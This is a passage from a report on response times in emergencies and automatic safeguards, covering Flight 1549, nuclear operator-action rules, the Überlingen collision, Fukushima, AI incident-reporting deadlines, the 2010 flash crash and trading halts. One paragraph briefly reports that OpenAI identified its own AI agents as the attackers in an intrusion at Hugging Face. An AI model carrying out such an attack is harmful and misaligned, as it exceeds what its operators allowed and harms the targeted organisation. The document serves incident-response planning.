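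A single run cannot establish exactly when a return became impossible, but the comparison shows that it is misleading to judge a response by what was physically possible at the first instant. The 35 seconds are the time allowed for a trained crew already at the controls to recognize the problem and decide what to do. Someone paged at home will almost certainly need longer.

The crew's checklist and training were meant for a different emergency. Airbus had written the checklist for losing both engines on the assumption that they would fail above 20,000 feet, and it included 30-second waits between restart attempts. The crew did not get past its first part. In US Airways' simulator sessions, the engines failed at 25,000 feet and one always restarted, so pilots never practised a forced landing. The NTSB contacted other US operators of the A320, and none trained crews for losing both engines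 at low altitude. Training still helped the first officer, who had just finished his and knew at once where to find the procedure. The captain credited his own training with teaching him to keep control of the aircraft first.

The captain's reasoning looks much like that of Klein's commanders. He ruled out LaGuardia, ruled out Teterboro as too far away, and took the only other surface long, wide and smooth enough to land on. He also considered what would happen if he was wrong. He called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short there would be nowhere else to land. When someone has seconds to decide and little certainty, the option whose failure is easiest to survive may be better than the one with the best possible result.

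### Why nuclear regulators do not count on quick action

Nuclear engineers turned this limit into a design rule. Under the 30-minute rule, which German regulators use, a plant's safety analysis may not rely on operators to do anything in the first half hour of an accident. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe during that time. Operators may still act, but they have time to work out what is wrong before the plant's safety depends on them.

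US practice has no single minimum time for operator action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978, according to NRC's *Item B-17*, because existing plants relied on operators to act during certain disturbances. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) then wrote a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets out how to work out the minimum time a designer must allow before relying on an operator's action. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) also requires plants to validate the times and keep track of them.

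The NRC has had to defend the principle against plant owners who wanted to rely more on people. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned of a recent rise in changes that relied more on operators and repeated that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". The owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey had redesigned a switch between two sources of emergency cooling water, which left operators 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small leak. The NRC objected that the owner had no adequate evidence that operators could meet that time in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure, and the analysis left out mistakes the operators might plausibly make. The NRC took enforcement action at Prairie Island in Minnesota, where the owner gave operators the time they needed by assuming that a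 canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive one for at least an hour.

An AI company could apply the same test to its incident plans without copying the half hour. It would list each step that depends on a person, time it in a realistic exercise in which the first attempt goes wrong, and compare the result with how fast the harm could grow. If a step takes too long, the company should automate it or change the system so the plan no longer needs it. The calculation is harder than for a reactor because AI companies, unlike nuclear engineers, have no defined set of accidents to plan for.

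### When a person contradicts the machine

Automatic protection creates a new problem if people can give orders at the same time. At 21:35:32 UTC on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects another aircraft on a collision course and advises the pilots to climb or descend. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

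That night the TCAS equipment advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The Swiss air traffic controller, who could not see those advisories, told the Tupolev to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), which draws on the first details of the cockpit recording, reports that he spoke within seconds of the automatic order. Later accounts put his first instruction slightly before it. Either way, the Tupolev's crew received contradictory orders at almost the same moment. The controller repeated his instruction 14 seconds after first giving it, and the pilot acknowledged it and descended. About half a minute later the Tupolev hit the freighter, whose crew was descending as TCAS had advised.

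In the Überlingen collision, either the controller's instructions or the automatic TCAS advisories would probably have separated the aircraft on their own. The crew had no time to discover that the two conflicted, let alone discuss which to believe, so they needed a rule already in place, but the existing one was unclear. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, German investigators found that the international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. They criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, most widely. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic advisory even when a controller orders the opposite.

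EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic agency, described a similar conflict in a safety bulletin issued that same month. A controller busy with another problem told a Boeing 737 to descend when it was less than five nautical miles from an oncoming aircraft at the same height. Seconds later TCAS issued an advisory for the other aircraft to descend too. Its pilot followed the advisory and immediately told the controller. Such reports let controllers know which advisories TCAS has already issued. If software can stop an AI system while engineers are working on it, the engineers will likewise need to be notified when the software has acted and to have a rule on whether they may overrule it.

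### How long committees take

For a committee to act, someone must contact the members, gather enough of them, brief them, get them to agree on an action, and pass the order to people who can carry it out. These steps mostly have to happen in order. A lone commander at a fire largely skips them because he can see the fire and give the order himself.

Briefing is hard because experts often cannot explain what they have recognised. The neonatal nurses could not at first say how they knew a baby was ill, and researchers had to go through cases with them to find the cues. A nurse can act on such a judgement herself, or at least call a doctor, but to convince a dozen officials over a bad phone line she would need reasons, which she might not have yet.

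After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power at the Fukushima nuclear plant, the Japanese government took more than four and a half hours from the formal notice to order an evacuation, according to times recorded by official inquiries.

| Local time | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 16:45 | The plant's owner notifies the government that emergency cooling may have failed at two reactors | – |
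| 17:42 | The industry minister asks the prime minister to approve an emergency declaration | 57 minutes |
| 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 21:23 | The government orders people within three kilometres to evacuate | 2 hours 20 minutes |

During the second interval, the prime minister left for a meeting with other party leaders. The largest releases of radioactive material came on later days, so the delay may have done little harm to nearby residents. A faster emergency would not have allowed such a delay. On the morning of 11 September 2001, for instance, US officials were still setting up their conference calls when the third hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon.

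One case in Klein's fire study was a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. Several fire departments were involved, nobody was clearly in charge at first, and the local commanders had never seen anything like it. Of the 22 decisions in that fire, 15 took more than two minutes, compared with 4 of the 134 in all the other incidents. Commanders deliberated over eight of the 22, almost always in a group. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the unfamiliar fire, but a first-of-its-kind AI incident would probably involve both a group and an unfamiliar situation.

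Deciding who is in charge before an emergency leaves fewer steps to take during it. When Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson, federal regulations already put the US Coast Guard in command on the water, and its commander had closed the river to other traffic by about 15:35, roughly five minutes after the landing. On shore, local agencies set up four separate command posts in two states. The ferry company whose captains were in radio contact with the Coast Guard had earlier asked to join the states' mass-casualty exercises. The authorities had refused, but let it join the day after the accident.

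Even top government officials can decide quickly if their meeting is small and rehearsed, as with nuclear warning crews, whose procedures allow only minutes. But such a meeting gives up the chance to question the plan. Kahneman and Klein recommend a quick way to recover some of that chance, called a premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each take two minutes to write down why. A committee with half an hour has time to do this before restarting a system or making an announcement it cannot take back. If the harm is doubling every few minutes, someone else should stop it before the committee meets.

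### What reporting deadlines can do

Governments mostly learn of AI incidents from the companies involved, and the law gives those companies days to report. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours.

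All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so none applies to an incident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI identified its own agents as the Hugging Face attackers on 20 July. Under a 72-hour limit, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attackers' last recorded action. Under a 15-day limit, it would have been due on 4 August. It is doubtful that these laws would have covered the attack, since the EU deadlines for high-risk systems concern products on the market and the California definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The Dutch institute finished containing its intrusion in about 28 hours, well within even New York's limit. The theft of cloud secrets that Microsoft timed at five minutes would have ended before anyone could have started a report.

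These reports can help officials spot patterns and warn the next target, and a company that must report has a reason to investigate properly. Legislators did not write the deadlines to stop an incident in progress. The content of a warning may also matter as much as its speed. In July, two stolen credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations. A short list of stolen credentials and the servers the intruders used, sent on the first day, could help other responders more than a complete account sent on the fifteenth day.

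## The 2010 flash crash minute by minute

US share prices were already falling on Thursday 6 May 2010, as investors worried that Greece would default on its debts. Shortly after 14:40 Eastern time, they collapsed. The main indexes lost more than 5 percent in five minutes and regained more than 5 percent within the next ten. Some shares briefly sold for one cent. Larry Leibowitz, testifying for the company that runs the New York Stock Exchange, put the fall at about $1 trillion in market value (*Written Statement of Larry Leibowitz*, 2010). Nobody in authority had time to make a decision during the crash. At the turning point, exchange software stopped trading in a single product for five seconds.

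That product was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares sell E-minis as a hedge, because they then make money on the futures if share prices fall.

At 14:32 a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much, bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, bought futures while selling shares, which spread the fall in futures prices to the stock market.

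Two US regulators investigated the crash, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. The times below are Eastern and come mainly from their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and their final report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The figures for 14:41 and 14:45:13 come from FOW's trade-press account of the final report, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

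| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The sell program starts |
| 14:41–14:44 | E-mini prices fall about 3 percent |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another |
| 14:45:28 | Exchange software pauses E-mini trading |
| 14:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and prices start to recover |
| 14:45–14:47 | The main share indexes reach their lows |
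| 14:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares sell for $39.37, 36 percent below their price at 14:40 |
| 14:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 15:08 | E-minis and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

### The volume loop

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. This method is meant to make the program sell quickly when there are many buyers and slowly when there are few, but on 6 May volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers. Between 14:30 and 15:00 traders exchanged about ten times as many E-minis as usual for that half-hour, while the number of waiting orders fell and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened.

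The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. The high-frequency traders who buy them do not want to keep them, so they resell them, often to one another, and every resale adds to the volume. If volume reaches 140,000 contracts, the program sells 12,600, even if no new investor wants to own any. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this as positive feedback, in which selling raises volume and higher volume speeds up the selling.

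How far the loop can go depends on how often the contracts change hands. In a simple model, other business adds *B* contracts a minute and each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading. If *V* is one minute's volume, the next minute's is

V′ = B + 0.09·m·V

With *B* at 50,000, volume levels off at about 91,000 contracts a minute when *m* is 5 and about 179,000 when *m* is 8. If *m* is above 11.1, which is 1 divided by 0.09, volume keeps growing until the program has sold everything or something stops the trading.

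Nobody has published a measured value of *m* for that afternoon, but contracts were changing hands very fast. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all E-mini volume but added only about 200 contracts to their net position, or one for roughly every 135 they traded.

### The five-second pause

The E-mini trades only on Globex, the electronic system of the Chicago exchange company CME Group. Globex had a circuit breaker called Stop Logic for one kind of cascade. Many traders leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another trader's stop order, and so on.

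Stop Logic pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds when the latest trade would trigger a series of stop orders that would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The system then sets a new price through the same kind of auction that opens each trading day. If the waiting orders would still produce a trade more than six points from the last one, the system extends the pause by five seconds. CME had built the safeguard for quiet markets at night, when a few orders can move prices sharply.

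At 14:45:27 traders sold 1,100 contracts, worth about $58 million, and the price fell 12.75 points, or 1.2 percent, in half a second. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts then remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Stop Logic halted trading one second later. Trading reopened with a sale of 1,753 contracts at 1,056.75, slightly above the day's low of 1,056. By 14:53 the price was 1,118, higher than it had been at 14:40.

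Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but hardly anyone could have worked out what was happening and chosen a response in that time. The investigators of Flight 1549 allowed a trained crew 35 seconds to do so.

### Why the market-wide circuit breakers did not trip

US exchanges also had circuit breakers that could halt the whole stock market. They adopted them in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 23 percent in one day in October 1987. According to an SEC bulletin, the breakers in force in 2010 would trip if the Dow fell 10, 20 or 30 percent in a day, measured against an average from an earlier month. Fortune's *The stock market's insane drop explained* (2010) puts the first trigger at 1,050 points. At its lowest the Dow was 9.16 percent, or about 995 points, below the previous day's close, which was short of that trigger.

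Another 55 points would not have halted trading either, because after 14:30 only a 20 percent fall would do so. A 10 percent fall stopped the market for an hour before 14:00 and for half an hour between 14:00 and 14:30.

The exchanges had designed these rules for declines lasting hours, when a long halt would give people time to find out what was happening and arrange to buy. In 2010 the Dow fell and began to recover within minutes. A halt at the bottom would have kept prices there for half an hour or more, just as they were about to rebound.

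### Why single shares kept collapsing

Many individual shares reached their lows after E-mini prices had begun to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made between 14:40 and 15:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 14:40. Such trades were rare, and about 98 percent of the trades below the 14:40 price were within 10 percent of it. According to preliminary figures, about 3.6 million shares sold at losses of 90 percent or more, for an average of 16 cents each.

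Stop orders caused much of the damage. In the stock market, a stop order could become an instruction to sell at any price. Once buyers had left, the only remaining bids were often "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that dealers posted to meet their duty to quote a price. CME had prevented this in futures by giving every stop order a lowest acceptable price, and it cancelled no E-mini trades that day.

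The NYSE's protection against sharp price moves may have made the crash worse. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange slowed trading in it and paused so that more buyers could arrive. But investors could trade the same share on many other exchanges and private systems, none of which paused with it. Orders from investors who would not wait went to those venues, which sometimes had fewer buyers. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* argues that the slow-downs probably accelerated the fall, because the NYSE and Nasdaq together handled only about half of US share trading, down from 75 percent five years earlier.

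The regulators left the matter open in their preliminary findings, reporting that some people blamed the slow-downs for driving buyers away while others thought they had attracted enough buyers to absorb some of the selling. The slow-downs cannot easily explain the worst cases. About 70 percent of the securities that fell 60 percent or more were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or other assets, and almost all of those had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange. Two other exchanges had stopped sending orders to Arca shortly before 14:40 because it was responding too slowly, which may have cut the funds off from some of their usual buyers.

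The E-mini pause did not have this weakness. Traders had nowhere else to buy or sell E-minis, so everybody had to wait.

### Whether the pause caused the rebound

The timing is the strongest evidence that the pause stopped the fall. Prices had been falling for minutes and began to rise as soon as trading resumed. In a slide presentation, CFTC and SEC staff (2010) dated the rebound from the pause, and buy and sell orders were closer to balance afterwards. It is also plausible that a pause would have this effect, because it lets buyers place orders without guessing how much further the price will fall in the next half-second.

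CME had a strong interest in this explanation. When the final report came out, CME Group (2010) issued a statement crediting the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally" and urging regulators to require similar safeguards in other markets. It also defended the fund's orders, which had passed through CME's own system. In a separate study, CME Group compared price swings in E-minis with those in SPY, the main fund tracking the same index, which had no such pause. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's range within a minute was as little as a fifth of SPY's. The comparison supports the claim that the futures market was more orderly, but SPY also differed in trading on many venues.

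There are reasons to doubt that a five-second pause could have turned the market around. The selling program set its pace by the previous minute's volume, and trading had been frantic for almost all of that minute, so the pause cannot have slowed it much. The gap between buying and selling prices stayed unusually wide until 14:50:40. CFTC staff learned in interviews that several of the most active traders had stopped trading within seconds of the pause and returned only later, so the pause may have driven away some potential buyers. Prices had also fallen so far that long-term investors may have been about to buy anyway.

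The Stop Logic pause on 6 May probably helped buyers return when they did, but nobody can show that prices would have kept falling without it. Stop Logic had paused trading in CME's share-index futures 28 times between 2007 and the crash, including 13 times in the E-mini. Comparing what prices did after those pauses with what they did after similar falls without a pause would give better evidence than a single afternoon.

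### The dispute over causes

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report by the CFTC and SEC, gave the fund's program a central role. CME objected that the fund made less than 5 percent of E-mini sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. But a program that follows the previous minute's volume falls behind whenever volume is rising. In the example above, when volume jumps from 50,000 contracts to 140,000, the program still sells 4,500, or 3.2 percent of the new total. The low share is therefore compatible with the loop, though it means that other traders did more than 95 percent of the selling in those minutes.

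A better objection is that the program sold more than twice as fast after the pause, while prices were rising. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards. The fund's selling was clearly not enough to push prices down when there were buyers, which suggests that the program did so much harm before 14:45 mainly because buyers were already leaving.

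Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level records of every E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders tended to buy as prices ticked up and sell as prices ticked down, which would add to the selling in a steep fall even though no program had malfunctioned. Together, the high-frequency traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account relied partly on an early version of their analysis, so the study is not an independent check on the regulators.

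Kirilenko and colleagues summarise other research on the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the flow of orders hours before it began. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between E-mini and SPY prices may have broken, which would have cut the fund off from buyers in the stock market. The data company Nanex claimed that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind.

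In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute to mislead other traders. The authorities said that his sell orders on 6 May had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year's home confinement in 2020. His plea establishes that he manipulated the market over several years, but not how much he contributed to the crash. By the authorities' own account, he had switched off the program that placed those orders at about 14:40, before the steepest fall. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but they cannot have directly caused the last five minutes of the fall.

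### How long the explanation took

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days and dated the final report 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. They had to reconstruct trading in more than 7,800 securities, millisecond by millisecond, from records that each exchange kept in its own format. The same trader could appear under different names at different brokers. Stop Logic had needed none of this information, because its rule depended only on prices and waiting orders. The regulators also acted before they had a full explanation, announcing in the preliminary findings that they expected the exchanges to propose automatic halts for individual shares.

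## Trading halts since 2010 and how they have failed

US exchanges have two kinds of automatic halt, both of which took their present form after the 2010 flash crash. Price bands pause trading in a single share that moves too fast. Market-wide halts stop trading in all shares when the market falls too far in a day. Both act within seconds, without a human decision. But halts in the US and China have sometimes failed to calm a fall and may have made it worse. Some had thresholds too close together, some left a linked market trading, and some ended before anyone knew what prices should be.

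### Price bands on single shares

The exchanges filed their plan for price bands, which traders call "limit up-limit down", in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The bands apply on every US exchange and on private trading venues, so investors can no longer avoid a pause by sending orders elsewhere, as they did when the NYSE slowed trading in 2010. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reprints the rules, which work as follows between 9:30 and 16:00 Eastern time.

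1. A data processor averages the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes. When this average is at least 1 percent away from the current reference price, it becomes the new reference price and stays in force for at least 30 seconds.
2. The processor adds a fixed percentage to the reference price to get an upper band and subtracts it to get a lower band. Nobody may trade outside the bands.
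3. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, the share enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds.
4. If traders have not filled or cancelled the orders at the band by then, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes.
5. The listing exchange reopens trading, normally with an auction, and the auction price becomes the next reference price.

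According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the bands are 5 percent for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most other securities. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the 5 percent bands double for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's share has a reference price of $100 at noon, so its bands are $95 and $105. Bad news arrives, and within a minute sellers have cut the lowest offer to $95, the minimum allowed. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which gives investors time to read the news and submit orders for the auction. If the auction produces a price of $92, the new bands are $87.40 and $96.60, and another fast fall of 5 percent would cause a second pause.

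The bands limit how fast a share can fall, but not how far. If a share loses 1 percent a minute in steady trading, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 percent above the latest price. The reference price changes only in steps, so it can lag by about another 1 percent, but the share would still not reach the lower band. It could lose 26 percent in half an hour without a pause. At 2 percent a minute, it would hit the band in about three minutes. This limit on speed suits a protection against machine-speed harm, because a slower fall leaves people time to act.

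The 15-second wait prevents many unnecessary pauses. In 2025 shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about one for every nine limit states. Pauses rose 22.5 percent from 2024. About 65 percent were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, while the roughly one thousand largest companies together averaged fewer than one pause a day. The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. But its report counts events and does not compare prices with and without a pause, so it provides little evidence of how much good the pauses did.

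### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 index with the previous day's close every second from 9:30. A fall of 7 percent from that close stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 15:25. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

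The market-wide halt rule measures a fall from a starting point that stays fixed all day, so it limits the fall's size but not its speed. If every share lost 1 percent a minute, no price band would trip, but the market would halt within eight minutes.

The exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds for trading halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms wrote at the SEC's request, gives the history.

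| Adopted | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None |
| April 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The first three sets of thresholds used the Dow and the last used the S&P 500. The exchanges fixed the 1988 and 1997 thresholds in points, so their percentage equivalents shrank as share prices rose. The percentages given for those years are the ones at adoption.

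### Thresholds too close together

The 1988 rules first halted trading nine years later, on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points, by then a drop of only 4.54 percent. Trading stopped at 14:36 for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow had lost another 200 points, triggering a second halt. Because this halt came in the last hour of the day, the exchanges closed until the next morning, when the market stabilised.

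SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence of a shortage of buyers. The first halt was therefore probably a false trip. According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry also concluded that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after trading resumed.

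Trading halts also failed in China in 2016. After large price swings in 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese shares, fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, then reached the 7 percent threshold seven minutes after trading reopened. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, the fourth trading day it was in force.

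Once the first Chinese halt ended, a further fall of about 2.1 percent was enough to close the market. Anyone who needed to sell that day knew this and had good reason to sell immediately. In the US today, the index has to fall about another 6.5 percent to get from the first threshold to the second, which stops trading for only 15 minutes.

### Why an approaching halt can speed up a fall

The magnet effect is the tendency of traders to sell faster as a halt approaches. In the flash crash the market-wide thresholds were too far away to matter much, but in China investors could see that the market was about to shut. Chen, Petukhov and Wang built a mathematical model in which the effect arises even though every investor has full information about prices and nobody panics. The *Journal of Finance* published a later version of their paper in 2024, with Xing as a fourth author.

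In the 2017 model, two groups of investors trade one stock and a riskless bond over a single day. The stock pays a dividend at the end of the day, and the expected dividend rises and falls at random as news arrives. The groups disagree about how fast the expected dividend will grow, and one group becomes more pessimistic after bad news. At any moment, the more optimistic group borrows from the other to buy more shares, and adjusts its holdings continuously as prices change. If the stock price falls a set percentage below its starting level, the stock market closes until the dividend is paid.

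Without a halt, the price is an average of what the share would cost if each group had the market to itself, weighted by wealth. In the simplest case, where the size of the disagreement never changes, the formula reduces to

1/S = w/S_o + (1 − w)/S_p

where S is the price, S_o and S_p are the prices that the optimists and the pessimists would set alone, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth.

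Once a halt closes the market, optimists cannot sell if the news gets worse, so any who have borrowed risk being unable to repay. They therefore stop borrowing. With no one to lend to, the pessimists have to keep all their wealth in the share, which they will do only if the price falls to what they think it is worth, S_p. The price at the moment of the halt is therefore S_p, however small the pessimists' share of wealth.

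Suppose optimists would price a share at $102 and pessimists at $96. If each group has half the wealth, the price without a halt would be $98.91, and a halt would lower it by 2.9 percent, to $96. If the pessimists have only a tenth of the wealth, the price without a halt would be $101.37, and a halt would lower it by 5.3 percent, also to $96. Chen and colleagues found it surprising that a halt lowers the price more when pessimists have less of the wealth.

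Optimistic investors who have borrowed know that they will have to repay their loans if a halt comes, so they start selling before it does. Bad news then lowers the price both because the dividend will probably be smaller and because a halt has become more likely. The price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold and reaches it more often than it would if no halt existed. Regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell that far in years without a halt will therefore underestimate how often the halt will be triggered.

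In the model, halts also make very large daily price swings less likely, though medium-sized ones become more common. Chen and colleagues conclude that halts leave investors worse off overall, because they can no longer use the market to share risk. But the model contains no market failure that a halt could correct, so this result measures the harm from halts and doesn't settle whether they are worthwhile. Chen and colleagues cite Greenwald and Stein, who argued in 1991 that a halt can improve trading when investors lack information, because it gives the information time to spread. Halts harm investors who trade to share risk, but if some are borrowing to bet on a wrong forecast, a rule that makes them borrow less could protect them.

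In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day. A 15-minute pause traps borrowers for much less time, so by the same reasoning, the magnet effect should be weaker at the US thresholds of 7 and 13 percent than at the thresholds of 7 percent in China and 20 percent in the US.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit-breaker rule of 2012 was not triggered until the Covid-19 pandemic, when it halted the US market on four days within two weeks. The MWCB Working Group recorded the times of the halts, and the falls listed below are measured from the previous day's close.

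| Date | Halt began | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 9:49:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9:50:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 9:45:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 13:11:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so buyers had not disappeared. Quotes moved less from second to second soon after trading resumed.

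On each of the four days, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index reached 7 percent, and kept it open until trading had resumed in every share. Because the officials did not have to decide whether to stop the market, they could spend the 15 minutes on reopening it.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that the halt mechanism worked. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The group compared the halt days with January and with other turbulent days, but neither comparison shows what would have happened without a halt. The group's members were also judging rules that the exchanges had written.

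*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, used trade-by-trade data to compare changes in affected shares with changes in a control group. It found that the halts raised volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading reopened. But they also increased trading and brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen furthest, so the study concluded that they were helpful on balance. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a more favourable conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to the copy published by DerivSource, returns on average stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Much of the disagreement may be about timing, since the first minutes after a halt can be volatile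 even if the next hour is calmer.

The working group also looked for a magnet effect and found no evidence of one at 7 or 13 percent. It noted that the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent below its previous close on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and as much as 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent threshold. On all four halt days the index fell further after reopening and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

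The model predicts that falls speed up near a threshold and that prices reach it more often, not that they always reach it, so two near misses are thin evidence against it. A better test would compare the speed of falls from, say, 6 to 7 percent with that of similar falls on days when no halt was possible, but there are few to compare. Since 1962 the S&P 500 has dropped 7 percent below its previous close on only 16 days, four of them the halt days of March 2020. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, where the model predicts the strongest effect, because the market has never come near it under the current rules.

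The figures support spacing the thresholds widely. Under China's 2016 rule, the same price movements would have closed the US market for the day on all four dates. On 9 March it would have closed before the partial recovery to 5.5 percent down that came shortly after trading resumed, and on 18 March before a rally that almost halved the day's loss.

### When a linked market keeps trading

US shares opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015, and price bands repeatedly paused trading in funds whose holdings were still hard to price. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) reports that 302 of the 1,569 exchange-traded funds on the US market moved far enough to trigger at least one pause.

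A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because dealers buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the shares it contains. They can do that only if the shares are trading. The usual explanation of the pauses is that many shares opened late that morning, so dealers could neither value the funds nor protect themselves against losses. They bid low or withdrew, and the funds' prices fell until they reached their bands and trading paused.

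Gerig and Murphy, who worked for the SEC, compared funds that paused with funds that did not. Of the 926 funds they studied, 231 paused, 180 of them for the first time in the first 15 minutes. The bands were then twice as wide during those minutes, so even a 10 percent band was too narrow for many large funds. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter whose waiting orders shrank most were five times as likely to pause as the quarter whose orders shrank least. Funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least with it. Fund size and usual dollar trading volume made no consistent difference.

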